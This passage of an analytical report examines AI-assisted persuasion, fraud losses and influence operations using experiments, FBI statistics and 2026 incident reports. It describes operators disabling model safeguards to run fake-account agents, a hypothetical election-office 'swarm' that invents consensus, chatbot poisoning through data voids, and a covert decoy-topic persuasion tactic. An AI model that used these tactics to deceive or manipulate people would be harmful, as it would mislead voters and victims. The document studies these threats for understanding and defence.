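Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure all three. In two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by people. The first experiment asked whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after either a conversation or a video, and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. These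 results apply to models from early 2025 and earlier. In the 2026 comparison with professional canvassers, the AI clearly outperformed them.

The researchers then tested whether people would choose to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

The next table shows how much this share matters if a campaign invites 10 million people and each conversation has the lasting 5 percentage-point effect.

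| Share who engage | Conversations | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.9% (the rate on Meta) | 90,000 | 4,500 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| 20% | 2 million | 100,000 |
| 100% (as in a laboratory) | 10 million | 500,000 |

The number of people persuaded falls by 99% when the participation rate in the laboratory is replaced with the rate on Meta, where 0.9% of people talk to the chatbot. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would persuade another 4,500 people, but a campaign could achieve the same gain by raising the share of people who talk to it to 1.8%.

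The bots in the 2026 American campaigns seem to have had similar difficulty. Vector Political held about one conversation for every hundred messages it sent. If each of 25,000 conversations had the effect that Lin's experiment found on American voting intentions, about 2 percentage points, the firm's 2.5 million messages would have gained its clients about 500 votes in total. This estimate may be too high, because many of the bots mainly asked voters for their views. A direct test would randomly withhold the bot from some voters and survey both groups near election day.

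Deception can raise engagement. About 10% of staff clicked on the AI-personalised phishing emails in Braunschweig. An email that seems to concern someone's work gives them a reason to respond, which an invitation to discuss immigration with a chatbot usually doesn't. A covert campaign could exploit this by starting conversations on a topic other than the one it wants to influence.

The people who accept an invitation may also differ from those in the experiments. The 5 pp effect is too high if they mostly agree with the campaign already, but it may be too low if they are curious and undecided. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta, so 5 pp seems more likely to be too high than too low.

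### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues recruited people for conversations in three ways and calculated the cost of each, assuming that one conversation in 20 persuades someone.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

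The AI cost about five cents per conversation, so almost all the money went to getting people to talk to it. Making the AI free would lower these prices by at most about 2%.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that video advertisements on YouTube cost $100 per persuaded voter. They started from the same lasting effect of 5 percentage points, then assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of that effect when nobody has asked the viewer to pay attention. This leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded in every 2,000. At $50 per thousand viewings, 2,000 viewings cost $100.

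The comparison favours the chatbot because it discounts only the advertisements' effect. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among 12 experts the researchers surveyed, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement persuades about one viewer in 140 and costs about $7 per persuaded voter. To match that at $2.64 per conversation, the chatbot would have to persuade 37 of every 100 people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. If the chatbot too had only 14% of its survey effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded person.

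The right discount for a chatbot is probably smaller than for an advertisement, because someone who types replies is paying attention. But the lower discount for advertisements has some support too. Trials near general elections suggest that contact changes very few votes, which is why Chen and colleagues chose the most pessimistic guess. Allcott's main estimate implies that presidential advertising on Facebook costs about $70 per net vote. A narrower definition of presidential advertisements reduces this to about $27, but both estimates are consistent with no effect. The evidence therefore does not show whether AI or advertising is cheaper.

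The word "voter" also makes the prices sound more useful to a campaign than they are. The 5-percentage-point effect is a change in support for a policy on immigrants' tuition fees, and someone can change their mind about that without changing their vote. Winning a vote for president would probably cost much more.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots were harder to scale than advertisements. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, enough to persuade about 5,500 people. Inviting 130 million adults through Meta would persuade about 57,000 if the response rate held, though the university's name on the advertisements may have raised that rate. A month of YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them under the 1% assumption, or 294,000 under the 14% assumption. Advertising's advantage in scale therefore depends on the same uncertain discount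 as its advantage in price.

An AI company that already has users does not face this recruitment problem. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that about half of American adults said they used chatbots and that millions were asking them about the 2026 elections. Some chatbots got facts about voting wrong or recommended candidates, though this is not evidence that any company was trying to steer voters. But when people start the conversation themselves, a chatbot's controller doesn't need to buy their attention, and the low engagement rates in the trials don't limit the controller's reach.

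## Losses recorded from fraud and intrusion

The phishing and chat experiments stopped before anyone lost money, so estimates of the real damage have to start from victims' reports. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints with total losses of $20.9 billion, an average of $20,699 per complaint (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Fraud, which mostly depends on deceiving somebody, made up almost 85% of the losses. Ransomware, software that locks a computer system until its owner pays, accounted for only $32 million, but that figure excludes lost business and repairs.

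### Average losses in four kinds of fraud

In business email fraud, criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts, phone numbers or video meetings to get a company to send them money. The romance category also includes other scams that exploit affection, such as calls from someone pretending to be a grandchild in trouble.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Complaints | Total loss | Average loss | Share of all complaints | Share of all losses |
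|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,127 | 19% | 1% |
| Romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,126 | 2% | 4% |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | 7% | 41% |
| Business email | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,005 | 2% | 15% |

Business email fraud cost about 109 times as much per complaint as phishing. Its harm appears concentrated and phishing's dispersed partly because the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type. If a criminal uses a password stolen through a phishing email to redirect a company's payment, the FBI may well record the loss under business email fraud.

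An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. The average loss per phishing victim would be $1,127 if every victim lost about that much, or if 99 in 100 lost nothing and the other lost $112,700. In the second case, the harm would be as concentrated as in business email fraud.

Investment fraud causes large losses to many victims, which should be difficult for a manipulator working by hand. Most of the money, $7.2 billion, went to cryptocurrency schemes, which the FBI attributes largely to scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The compounds reached many victims by adding workers, before software could do the work.

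Losses also vary with age. People over 60 filed 20% of the complaints but suffered 37% of the losses. They lost about $38,000 each, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Older people tend to have more savings, so more of them are worth a scammer's effort.

### More victims, but not much larger losses

If AI makes each person cheaper to approach, Herley's model predicts that fraudsters will pursue more people, including some with less to lose. Comparing the FBI's figures for 2023 and 2025 is a rough way to look for this change.

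| Type of fraud | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 191,561 | $63 | $1,127 |
| Romance | 17,823 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $40,100 |
| Investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $118,500 |
| Business email | 21,489 | 24,768 | $137,100 | $123,000 |

Total losses from investment fraud rose 89%, almost entirely because complaints rose 84%. In business email fraud, complaints rose 15% while the average loss fell 10%. Both changes fit the prediction, but they would also appear if criminals hired more people or more victims reported the crime. The FBI has been contacting victims of cryptocurrency fraud since January 2024, which may have prompted some of the additional complaints.

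The average phishing loss rose 18-fold in two years while complaints fell by a third. Phishing is unlikely to have become that much more damaging in that time. A change in who complains, or in how analysts classify complaints, could explain much of the rise.

### The video call at Arup

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in London. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. The suspicion faded during a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers, totaling about $25 million, to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

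The Arup deception cost as much as about 200 business email frauds or 22,000 phishing complaints, at the FBI's averages for 2025. The fraudsters needed to persuade only one person who could make large payments, and they did not need to break into Arup's computers.

The email alone had not convinced that person, so the deepfakes probably mattered. But Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. That is a lot of work for a single target, which makes the fraud much more like the high-effort attacks Herley describes than like automated phishing.

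### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That is about twice the total losses from business email fraud reported to the FBI in 2025. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

According to Binance's account, summarised in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the hackers used a fake job interview and a tampered software tool to get into engineers' computers. The breach began in June and grew through September and October, until it exposed the systems of developers who work on the exchange's cryptocurrency wallets. The final theft took minutes. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that the hackers also took over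 AI tools that Binance used internally.

The hackers could have carried out much of the attack without any AI of their own, because the AI tool they hijacked belonged to Binance and, as The Straits Times notes, fake job interviews are a well-known hacking technique. They may still have used AI to prepare the interview or write their messages, which an investigation of Binance's computers might not reveal. Many headlines gave the hijacked tool as much prominence as the fake interview.

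The case also shows why attackers don't need cheap AI when they could steal this much. Suppose 50 people worked on the theft for five months at $10,000 a month each. They would have cost $2.5 million, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking $6.3 billion would have justified the expense.

Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the company had replaced 98% of the affected assets. This protects customers, but the loss remains unless Binance recovers the stolen coins.

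### John Podesta's password

The theft of John Podesta's email shows that deceiving one person can affect a whole electorate. In March 2016 Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake Google security alert telling him to change his password. A member of the campaign's computer staff called the message "legitimate", and later said that he had meant to write the opposite. He also supplied the address of Google's real page, but somebody followed the link in the fake message, which gave the hackers access to the account.

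In a July 2018 indictment, American prosecutors accused Russian military intelligence officers of stealing more than 50,000 of Podesta's emails. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, released them in batches from 7 October 2016 until just before the election. The emails gave journalists and Clinton's opponents material throughout the last month of the campaign.

Podesta lost no money when his email account was hacked, so his case would add one complaint and $0 in losses to the FBI's statistics. Nearly all the harm was collective, and its size depended on what the account contained and how many people followed the news, not on how many people the hackers deceived.

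Nobody knows whether the leak changed the result. Donald Trump secured the presidency by winning Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined total of about 78,000 votes, so even a small effect could have been decisive. But every voter was exposed to the same news, so there is no comparison group. Russia's social media propaganda and the FBI's renewed interest in Clinton's own emails make the leak's effect even harder to isolate.

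Voters mostly read genuine emails, so the leak did not mislead them the way the fake alert misled Podesta. Some of the information may have been relevant to their choice. But a foreign intelligence service had secretly decided which side's private messages they would see, and there was no equivalent leak from Trump's campaign. A similar attack could harm the public even without a close election, for example by exposing diplomats or judges to blackmail.

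The attack was broader than it looks. According to the indictment, the hackers had targeted more than 300 people connected with the Clinton campaign and Democratic organisations. As in phishing aimed at a whole organisation, most attempts can fail if the attacker needs only one compromised account. Cheap, tailored phishing therefore helps this kind of attacker as well as the fraudster who wants thousands of victims.

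### AI's share of reported losses

In 2025 the FBI began to mark complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364, about 2% of all complaints. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, about 4% of the total. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of the $893 million.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Loss in those complaints | Share of the type's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
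| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email | 135 | $30 million | 1% |
| Romance | 626 | $19 million | 2% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10 million | 5% |

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) describes the $893 million as a minimum, because many victims cannot tell that a scammer used AI. The FBI similarly infers that victims often fail to notice AI from the large gap between AI-related and total investment losses, but that gap would also exist if most scammers did not use AI. Gressel's interviews provide better evidence, since all 34 of the scam insiders asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily.

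The $893 million figure could also be too high. A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI, whether or not AI helped to deceive anyone. A complaint about money lost on a fake "AI trading system" run entirely by people would count. When a scammer did use AI, the victim might have paid without it. The figure is therefore not a reliable minimum, and it doesn't estimate how much AI added to fraud losses.

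Averages for AI-related fraud are also sensitive to single large losses. Business email fraud complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all business email fraud. But there are only 135 such complaints, and one loss as large as Arup's would make up more than four-fifths of their total losses.

### The British assessment of AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security, said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software that directs AI agents to search an organisation's exposed systems for weaknesses and exploit them. Security professionals originally developed such software to test defences.

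The UK's cyber agency says that AI attack tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The tools also make a lot of "noise" that defenders can detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

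Attacks can do more harm without being novel. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attacker who gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions to break into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. If a search like that once took a skilled person several days, many organisations that were not worth the effort are now viable targets.

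The NCSC's November assessment covers attacks on computers, so it is only indirect evidence on social engineering. An earlier NCSC assessment concluded that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for social engineering. The agency's view of technical attacks is also changing quickly. On 1 December it described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That result shows what the best models can do, whereas the attackers described in the November assessment had mostly used cheaper ones.

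### What the statistics miss

Many victims never report a fraud, and some don't know that one is happening. The FBI notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them had been unaware of it. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that the true cost to Americans that year was $148.2 billion. The Federation's estimates for all losses, for cryptocurrency and for AI-enabled fraud are each about 7.1 times the FBI's figure, so it seems to have applied the same multiplier to all three. Reporting rates probably differ a good deal between types of fraud, because a company that has lost $120,000 has a strong reason to call the FBI, while the victim of a romance scam may be too ashamed.

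AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites a Federal Trade Commission figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams, the largest category, in 2025. The FBI's figure is $8.65 billion. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same victims can report to both agencies and others report to neither.

The FBI also changes its categories. In 2025 it added charity fraud and turned crimes against children from a crime type into a label that analysts can attach to other types. It has only one year of figures for AI, so they cannot show a trend. The crime types listed for 2025 add up to about 768,000 complaints, so nearly a quarter of the total has no listed type.

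These records give the number of reported victims, but not how many people the fraudsters contacted or what share of them were deceived. If reported victims double, fraudsters may have contacted twice as many people or become twice as convincing. Only trials, such as those on phishing, can distinguish these explanations.

### Checks that suit large losses

The simplest defence against fake payment requests is to confirm them through a second channel, such as a phone call. This works only if the person paying makes the call, using a number they already have. Additional channels did not protect Fideuram's chairman or the finance director in Singapore, because the fraudsters had started the contact on each one.

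If such a check takes ten minutes, it costs $5.76 of an employee's time at the average American wage used in Heiding's study. If a call always exposes the fraud, and each fraud would cost $123,005, the average for business email fraud, calling pays for itself when at least one request in about 21,000 is fraudulent. For a loss of $1,127, the average in phishing, at least one request in about 200 would have to be fraudulent. Manual checks therefore suit large payments, while small losses need automatic protection.

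Companies can also delay payments to new recipients and require a second person to approve large transfers. These rules have to apply to executives too, since a fraudster who can impersonate or deceive one will otherwise ask for an exception.

Fast reporting can help recover money that has already been sent. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze payments in 3,900 incidents and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. In March it had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The account's owner was another victim, and fraudsters had told them to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it. The 3,900 incidents averaged about $298,000 each and made up 0.4%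 of all complaints, so this help mostly reaches people and companies with large losses.

Podesta's account needed protection against a stolen password. A passkey or physical security key works only on the genuine website, so a fake page can't use it even if the user is fooled. Binance needed limits on how far an intruder could get from one engineer's computer, including through internal AI tools. According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft.

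Confirming a payment does little to protect victims of romance and investment scams, because they want to pay and trust the person asking for the money. Someone outside the relationship usually has to intervene. The FBI estimates that its warnings to cryptocurrency victims in 2025 saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. It stopped one victim from selling her house to invest $500,000 and referred 38 people to suicide intervention specialists.

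## Influence campaigns observed in use

Unlike a fraud, an influence campaign leaves no record of money lost. Investigators can often count the posts, articles and accounts it produces. It is harder to measure how many real people see them, and harder still to measure how they affect what those people believe or do. AI has made this material so easy to produce that a large amount of it is now weak evidence that a campaign reached or influenced people.

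### The 2024 elections

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Many officials and researchers had warned before the elections that deepfakes and AI-written propaganda could mislead voters on a large scale, but Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, concluded that AI had changed little. Meta reported that AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections.

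An earlier campaign run by people had given some reason to expect this. When the Internet Research Agency campaigned on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

However, the 2024 elections are a limited guide to later ones, because AI agents can now open accounts, post and answer replies, which people still mostly did themselves in 2024.

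### What AI companies found in 2026

AI companies can sometimes see a campaign before the public does, because its operators ask a model for text before they post it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that used Claude. OpenAI reported on two campaigns from China in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and on a fake Russian think tank in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

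Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign's content has spread. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stayed within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Operation | Output | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan marketer praising a minister | Batches of 50 tweets | None outside the network | One |
| Chinese network criticising US technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
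| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | Two |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian elections | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No known spread to real communities | Two |
| One operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels | Three |
| Fake Russian think tank | A website, social media posts and about a dozen Telegram channels | Mostly 10,000 to 20,000 followers per channel | Low Three |
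| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | National broadcasts and local news outlets | Four |

In these cases, how much a campaign published had little relation to how many people it reached. The French agency published about 127 articles per site in some 20 languages and had almost no readers, while the Russian operator reached more people because he supplied a radio station that already had listeners. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media.

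Some campaigns may have failed because they were detected early. Anthropic stopped the French operation before it could build an audience, so nobody knows how large that audience would have been. Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings are only roughly comparable. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three without evidence that it had reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried its videos, whereas OpenAI uses the category for campaigns that show some signs of reaching real audiences.

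Much of the operators' use of Claude was for office work. Iranian state institutions used it to write propaganda manuals and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. The Russian operator had it draft employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, score his staff's articles and recommend which employees to fire. Anthropic thinks some of this work would otherwise have needed an office of staff.

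Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher, discusses Anthropic's findings in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on quality. It cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. If readers find the articles equally credible, each one that is read may persuade as well as before.

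### Campaigns aimed at a few people

Some operations focused on specific people rather than a mass audience. Anthropic linked one to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style, then hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed about 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

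This is targeted manipulation, although software did most of the work. It could also cause concentrated harm, since a person in Iran who reveals opposition sympathies to a fake friend could be arrested.

Another operation, which Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, but it also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council and gathered detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. The Breakout Scale is a poor measure of such targeted work because persuading one influential diplomat might matter more than a million views.

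### Agents that ran every stage

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported, in a story republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), that groups in Iran, China and Israel had downloaded Chinese AI models and used them to run hundreds of agents. According to American officials and security researchers, the agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages with little human involvement. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

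Officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, posted memes against the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 accounts followed them in the first half of the year. This count is a loose measure of reach, because some followers may be fake and others may never read a post, and it provides no evidence that anyone changed their mind.

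IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, disputes the description of its work. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, says in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) that the company was conducting defensive research. He says it bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement with their comments. The accounts posted both for and against Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which fits a test better than an attempt to help one side, but would also fit an attempt to inflame the argument.

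If IntelEye bought its accounts, its agents did not carry out every stage, because someone else opened the accounts. Sellek doesn't explain why nine in ten failed, but the failures are consistent with Musser's point that maintaining fake accounts may cost propagandists more than writing posts.

The *Times* reported that the campaigns were crude but that their degree of automation worried officials. The newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous, and Meta, which had described Iranian and Israeli uses of AI in an August report, gave no details. Outsiders therefore can't check how autonomous the agents were.

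### How an AI swarm would work

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories that coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. Such agents could adapt to people's responses and work across several platforms with little human oversight.

Suppose a controller wants people in a town to distrust the local election office. Months before the vote, the controller's agents join local groups, posing as different residents, and chat about schools and football. Later, several of them mention problems at the election office, each in their own words and at different times. The agents record which complaints draw replies, write variations of those and drop the rest. Real residents then see many apparently unconnected neighbours agreeing, and some repeat the complaints.

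Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call this invented agreement "synthetic consensus". It works because agreement is good evidence only when people form their views independently. Suppose someone thinks a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, and that an honest neighbour is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, which raises the probability from 10% to 78%. If all five reports come from one controller who would have spread the rumour whether or not it was true, the probability should stay at 10%, but a reader who can't see that the reports share a source will be far too confident.

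Agents that vary their wording and timing are also harder to detect than earlier botnets, whose accounts posted similar things at similar times. The swarm paper, published in *Science* in January 2026, is a warning about harms that could occur, depending on how platforms and governments respond.

A swarm's audience may be too small for it to test messages as widely as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose. They suggest that swarms with enough feedback could run millions of small tests to find the most effective messages. If all 80,000 followers of the Iranian accounts took part in one comparison and 5% normally responded, the controller could detect a difference of about 0.44 percentage points between two versions, using the earlier formula. If the controller divided the same people among 100 separate tests, each could detect only differences of at least 4.4 points, which would nearly double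 the response rate. A swarm can easily generate millions of versions, but without a large audience it would mostly choose between them by luck.

Swarms could also undermine the fourth premise of the bounded-reach argument, that rival influences offset one another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues doubt that well-meaning groups could cancel out malicious swarms with swarms of their own, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest groups would not impersonate people. This reasoning applies to a contest between honest and dishonest campaigns, but two dishonest campaigns could still offset each other's effect on a vote.

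### Whether the 2026 campaigns were swarms

In October, a month after the *Times* story, Daniel Thilo Schroeder (lead author of both swarm papers), Lutscher and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. The October paper sorts AI-assisted campaigns into four levels, which help explain how that statement is compatible with the September reports. The last column of the table applies the paper's definitions to the campaigns described above.

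| Level | What the AI does | Closest cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | Russian state-media staff using Claude |
| 2. Coordinated personas | Supplies many distinct identities that people still largely direct | The French agency's fake newsrooms |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Agents respond to engagement and change messages or targets together, with less supervision | Possibly the campaigns in the *Times* |
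| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves | None reported |

An agent can carry out every stage of a campaign and still follow a fixed plan. The *Times* described agents that opened accounts, posted and coordinated, but it did not describe them learning from the public's responses or choosing new goals, so the campaigns could belong on the second or third level. The October paper treats the fourth level as speculative.

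The Bangladeshi operation is a simpler example of an automated campaign that did not adapt. Its program used Claude to generate fixed batches of 15 headlines and three false stories, so about 100 runs produced all of its known output. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. The operation needed little supervision, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it changed its approach when a story failed.

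Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with AI writing and varying the messages and real people supplying local knowledge, working accounts and their followers' trust. Such an operation could be more dangerous than a clumsy autonomous one, because real influencers already have an audience, which new fake accounts lack.

### Storm-1516 and what people talk about

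The best evidence of a campaign's effect in 2026 comes from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that relied heavily on human influencers. It invents stories, often with fake videos. Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and other researchers at Clemson University published a study of 11 of these stories in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Warren and Linvill explained the work in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

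The stories accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of corruption and extravagance. In one, his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. The campaign published each story online and used influencers to spread it in communities that wanted to believe it. Real users then repeated it, often without knowing where it came from.

The researchers counted posts on X about Zelenskyy that contained a word distinctive to each story, before and after the story appeared. "Cartier" was one such word, because almost nobody had mentioned it together with Zelenskyy before and the jewellery story is hard to tell without it. In the week after a story's release, an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy were about that story. The researchers also tracked the stories in Google searches.

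This is strong evidence that Storm-1516 changed the conversation. The words were so rare beforehand that coincidence can't explain much of the rise. If the posts were all additional, a conversation that would have had 100,000 posts gained about 8,700 more. But the measure doesn't separate belief from interest. People who mock or correct the jewellery story also write "Cartier", and the campaign's own posts count too. The 11 stories were also unusually well documented, which may be less likely for stories that attracted no attention.

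Linvill argues that changing what people discuss can be as powerful as changing what they believe, since politicians may mistake one for the other. That is plausible, but we can't tell from post counts whether any politician made this mistake. A campaign could also do harm by crowding out more important news.

### The false video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and the research company Graphika linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it on its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), before X suspended the account that posted it.

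The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot about the false claim, and all three repeated it. The likely cause is a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for a new accusation may find only what the accusers have published. AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the matter.

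People may trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post, and those who ask a chatbot may be trying to check whether the post is true. The propagandists gain this credibility without controlling the chatbot, and they may not have planned to influence it. But NewsGuard's questions can't show how many voters asked the same thing or believed the answer.

The video's 850,000 views do not measure how many votes it changed. Many viewers probably lived outside Texas or had already chosen a candidate. If a tenth of the views came from different Texas voters and the video changed 1% of their votes, it would have changed 850 votes. Both rates are invented, and the true number could be much higher or close to zero.

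Chatbots repeat propaganda most readily on obscure subjects. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested topics with little mainstream coverage. About 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The researchers chose topics where they expected chatbots to be vulnerable, so the rate for ordinary political questions is probably much lower.

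Some propagandists seem to target chatbots deliberately. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. The sites seem to reach mainly programs that collect text for training language models. If this works, a campaign that almost no one reads directly could still influence people through the chatbots they use.

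### Who the controllers are

The operators of the 2026 campaigns included governments, an exiled political movement, private firms and individuals. Several of the firms were working for hire, so it is harder to count who controlled the campaigns than who ran them.

The French agency changed its political position to suit whoever was paying, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Its clients were the controllers because they decided what the articles should promote, but Anthropic could not identify them. OpenAI similarly concluded that a private technology company serving provincial governments probably ran one Chinese campaign. Because a firm could work for several controllers, and a controller could hire several firms, seventy news sites may represent one interest or a dozen competing ones.

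Cheap AI has enabled some weak actors to run influence campaigns. The Bangladeshi operator, working alone, produced a stream of false news, and the Kenyan marketer used the same method for politics as for retail brands. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, argues in *Weaponising AI* (2026) that AI gives such people abilities that only well-funded states used to have. This is true of writing and translation, but the known cases don't show weak actors gaining audiences comparable to those of such states.

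Stronger actors seem to have gained more reach because they could combine easily produced text with channels they already controlled. At Russian state media, Claude let one staff member do far more work, and at least some of the results went on air. In the Central African Republic, the operator could reach people who never use social media. This matters across much of the continent, since only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, according to figures that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite.

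So far, AI has spread the ability to produce propaganda more widely than the ability to get people to see it. The evidence is limited, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and may have left out hundreds of small operators. A small group could also gain an audience cheaply by copying Storm-1516's methods and paying a few influencers.

### What detection misses

Public evidence covers only detected campaigns, and AI companies can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. OpenAI says China's strategy for influence operations emphasises Chinese models run locally. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably overrepresent operators who prefer American models or take fewer precautions. Campaigns that successfully hide their source are missing altogether and may be the most effective.

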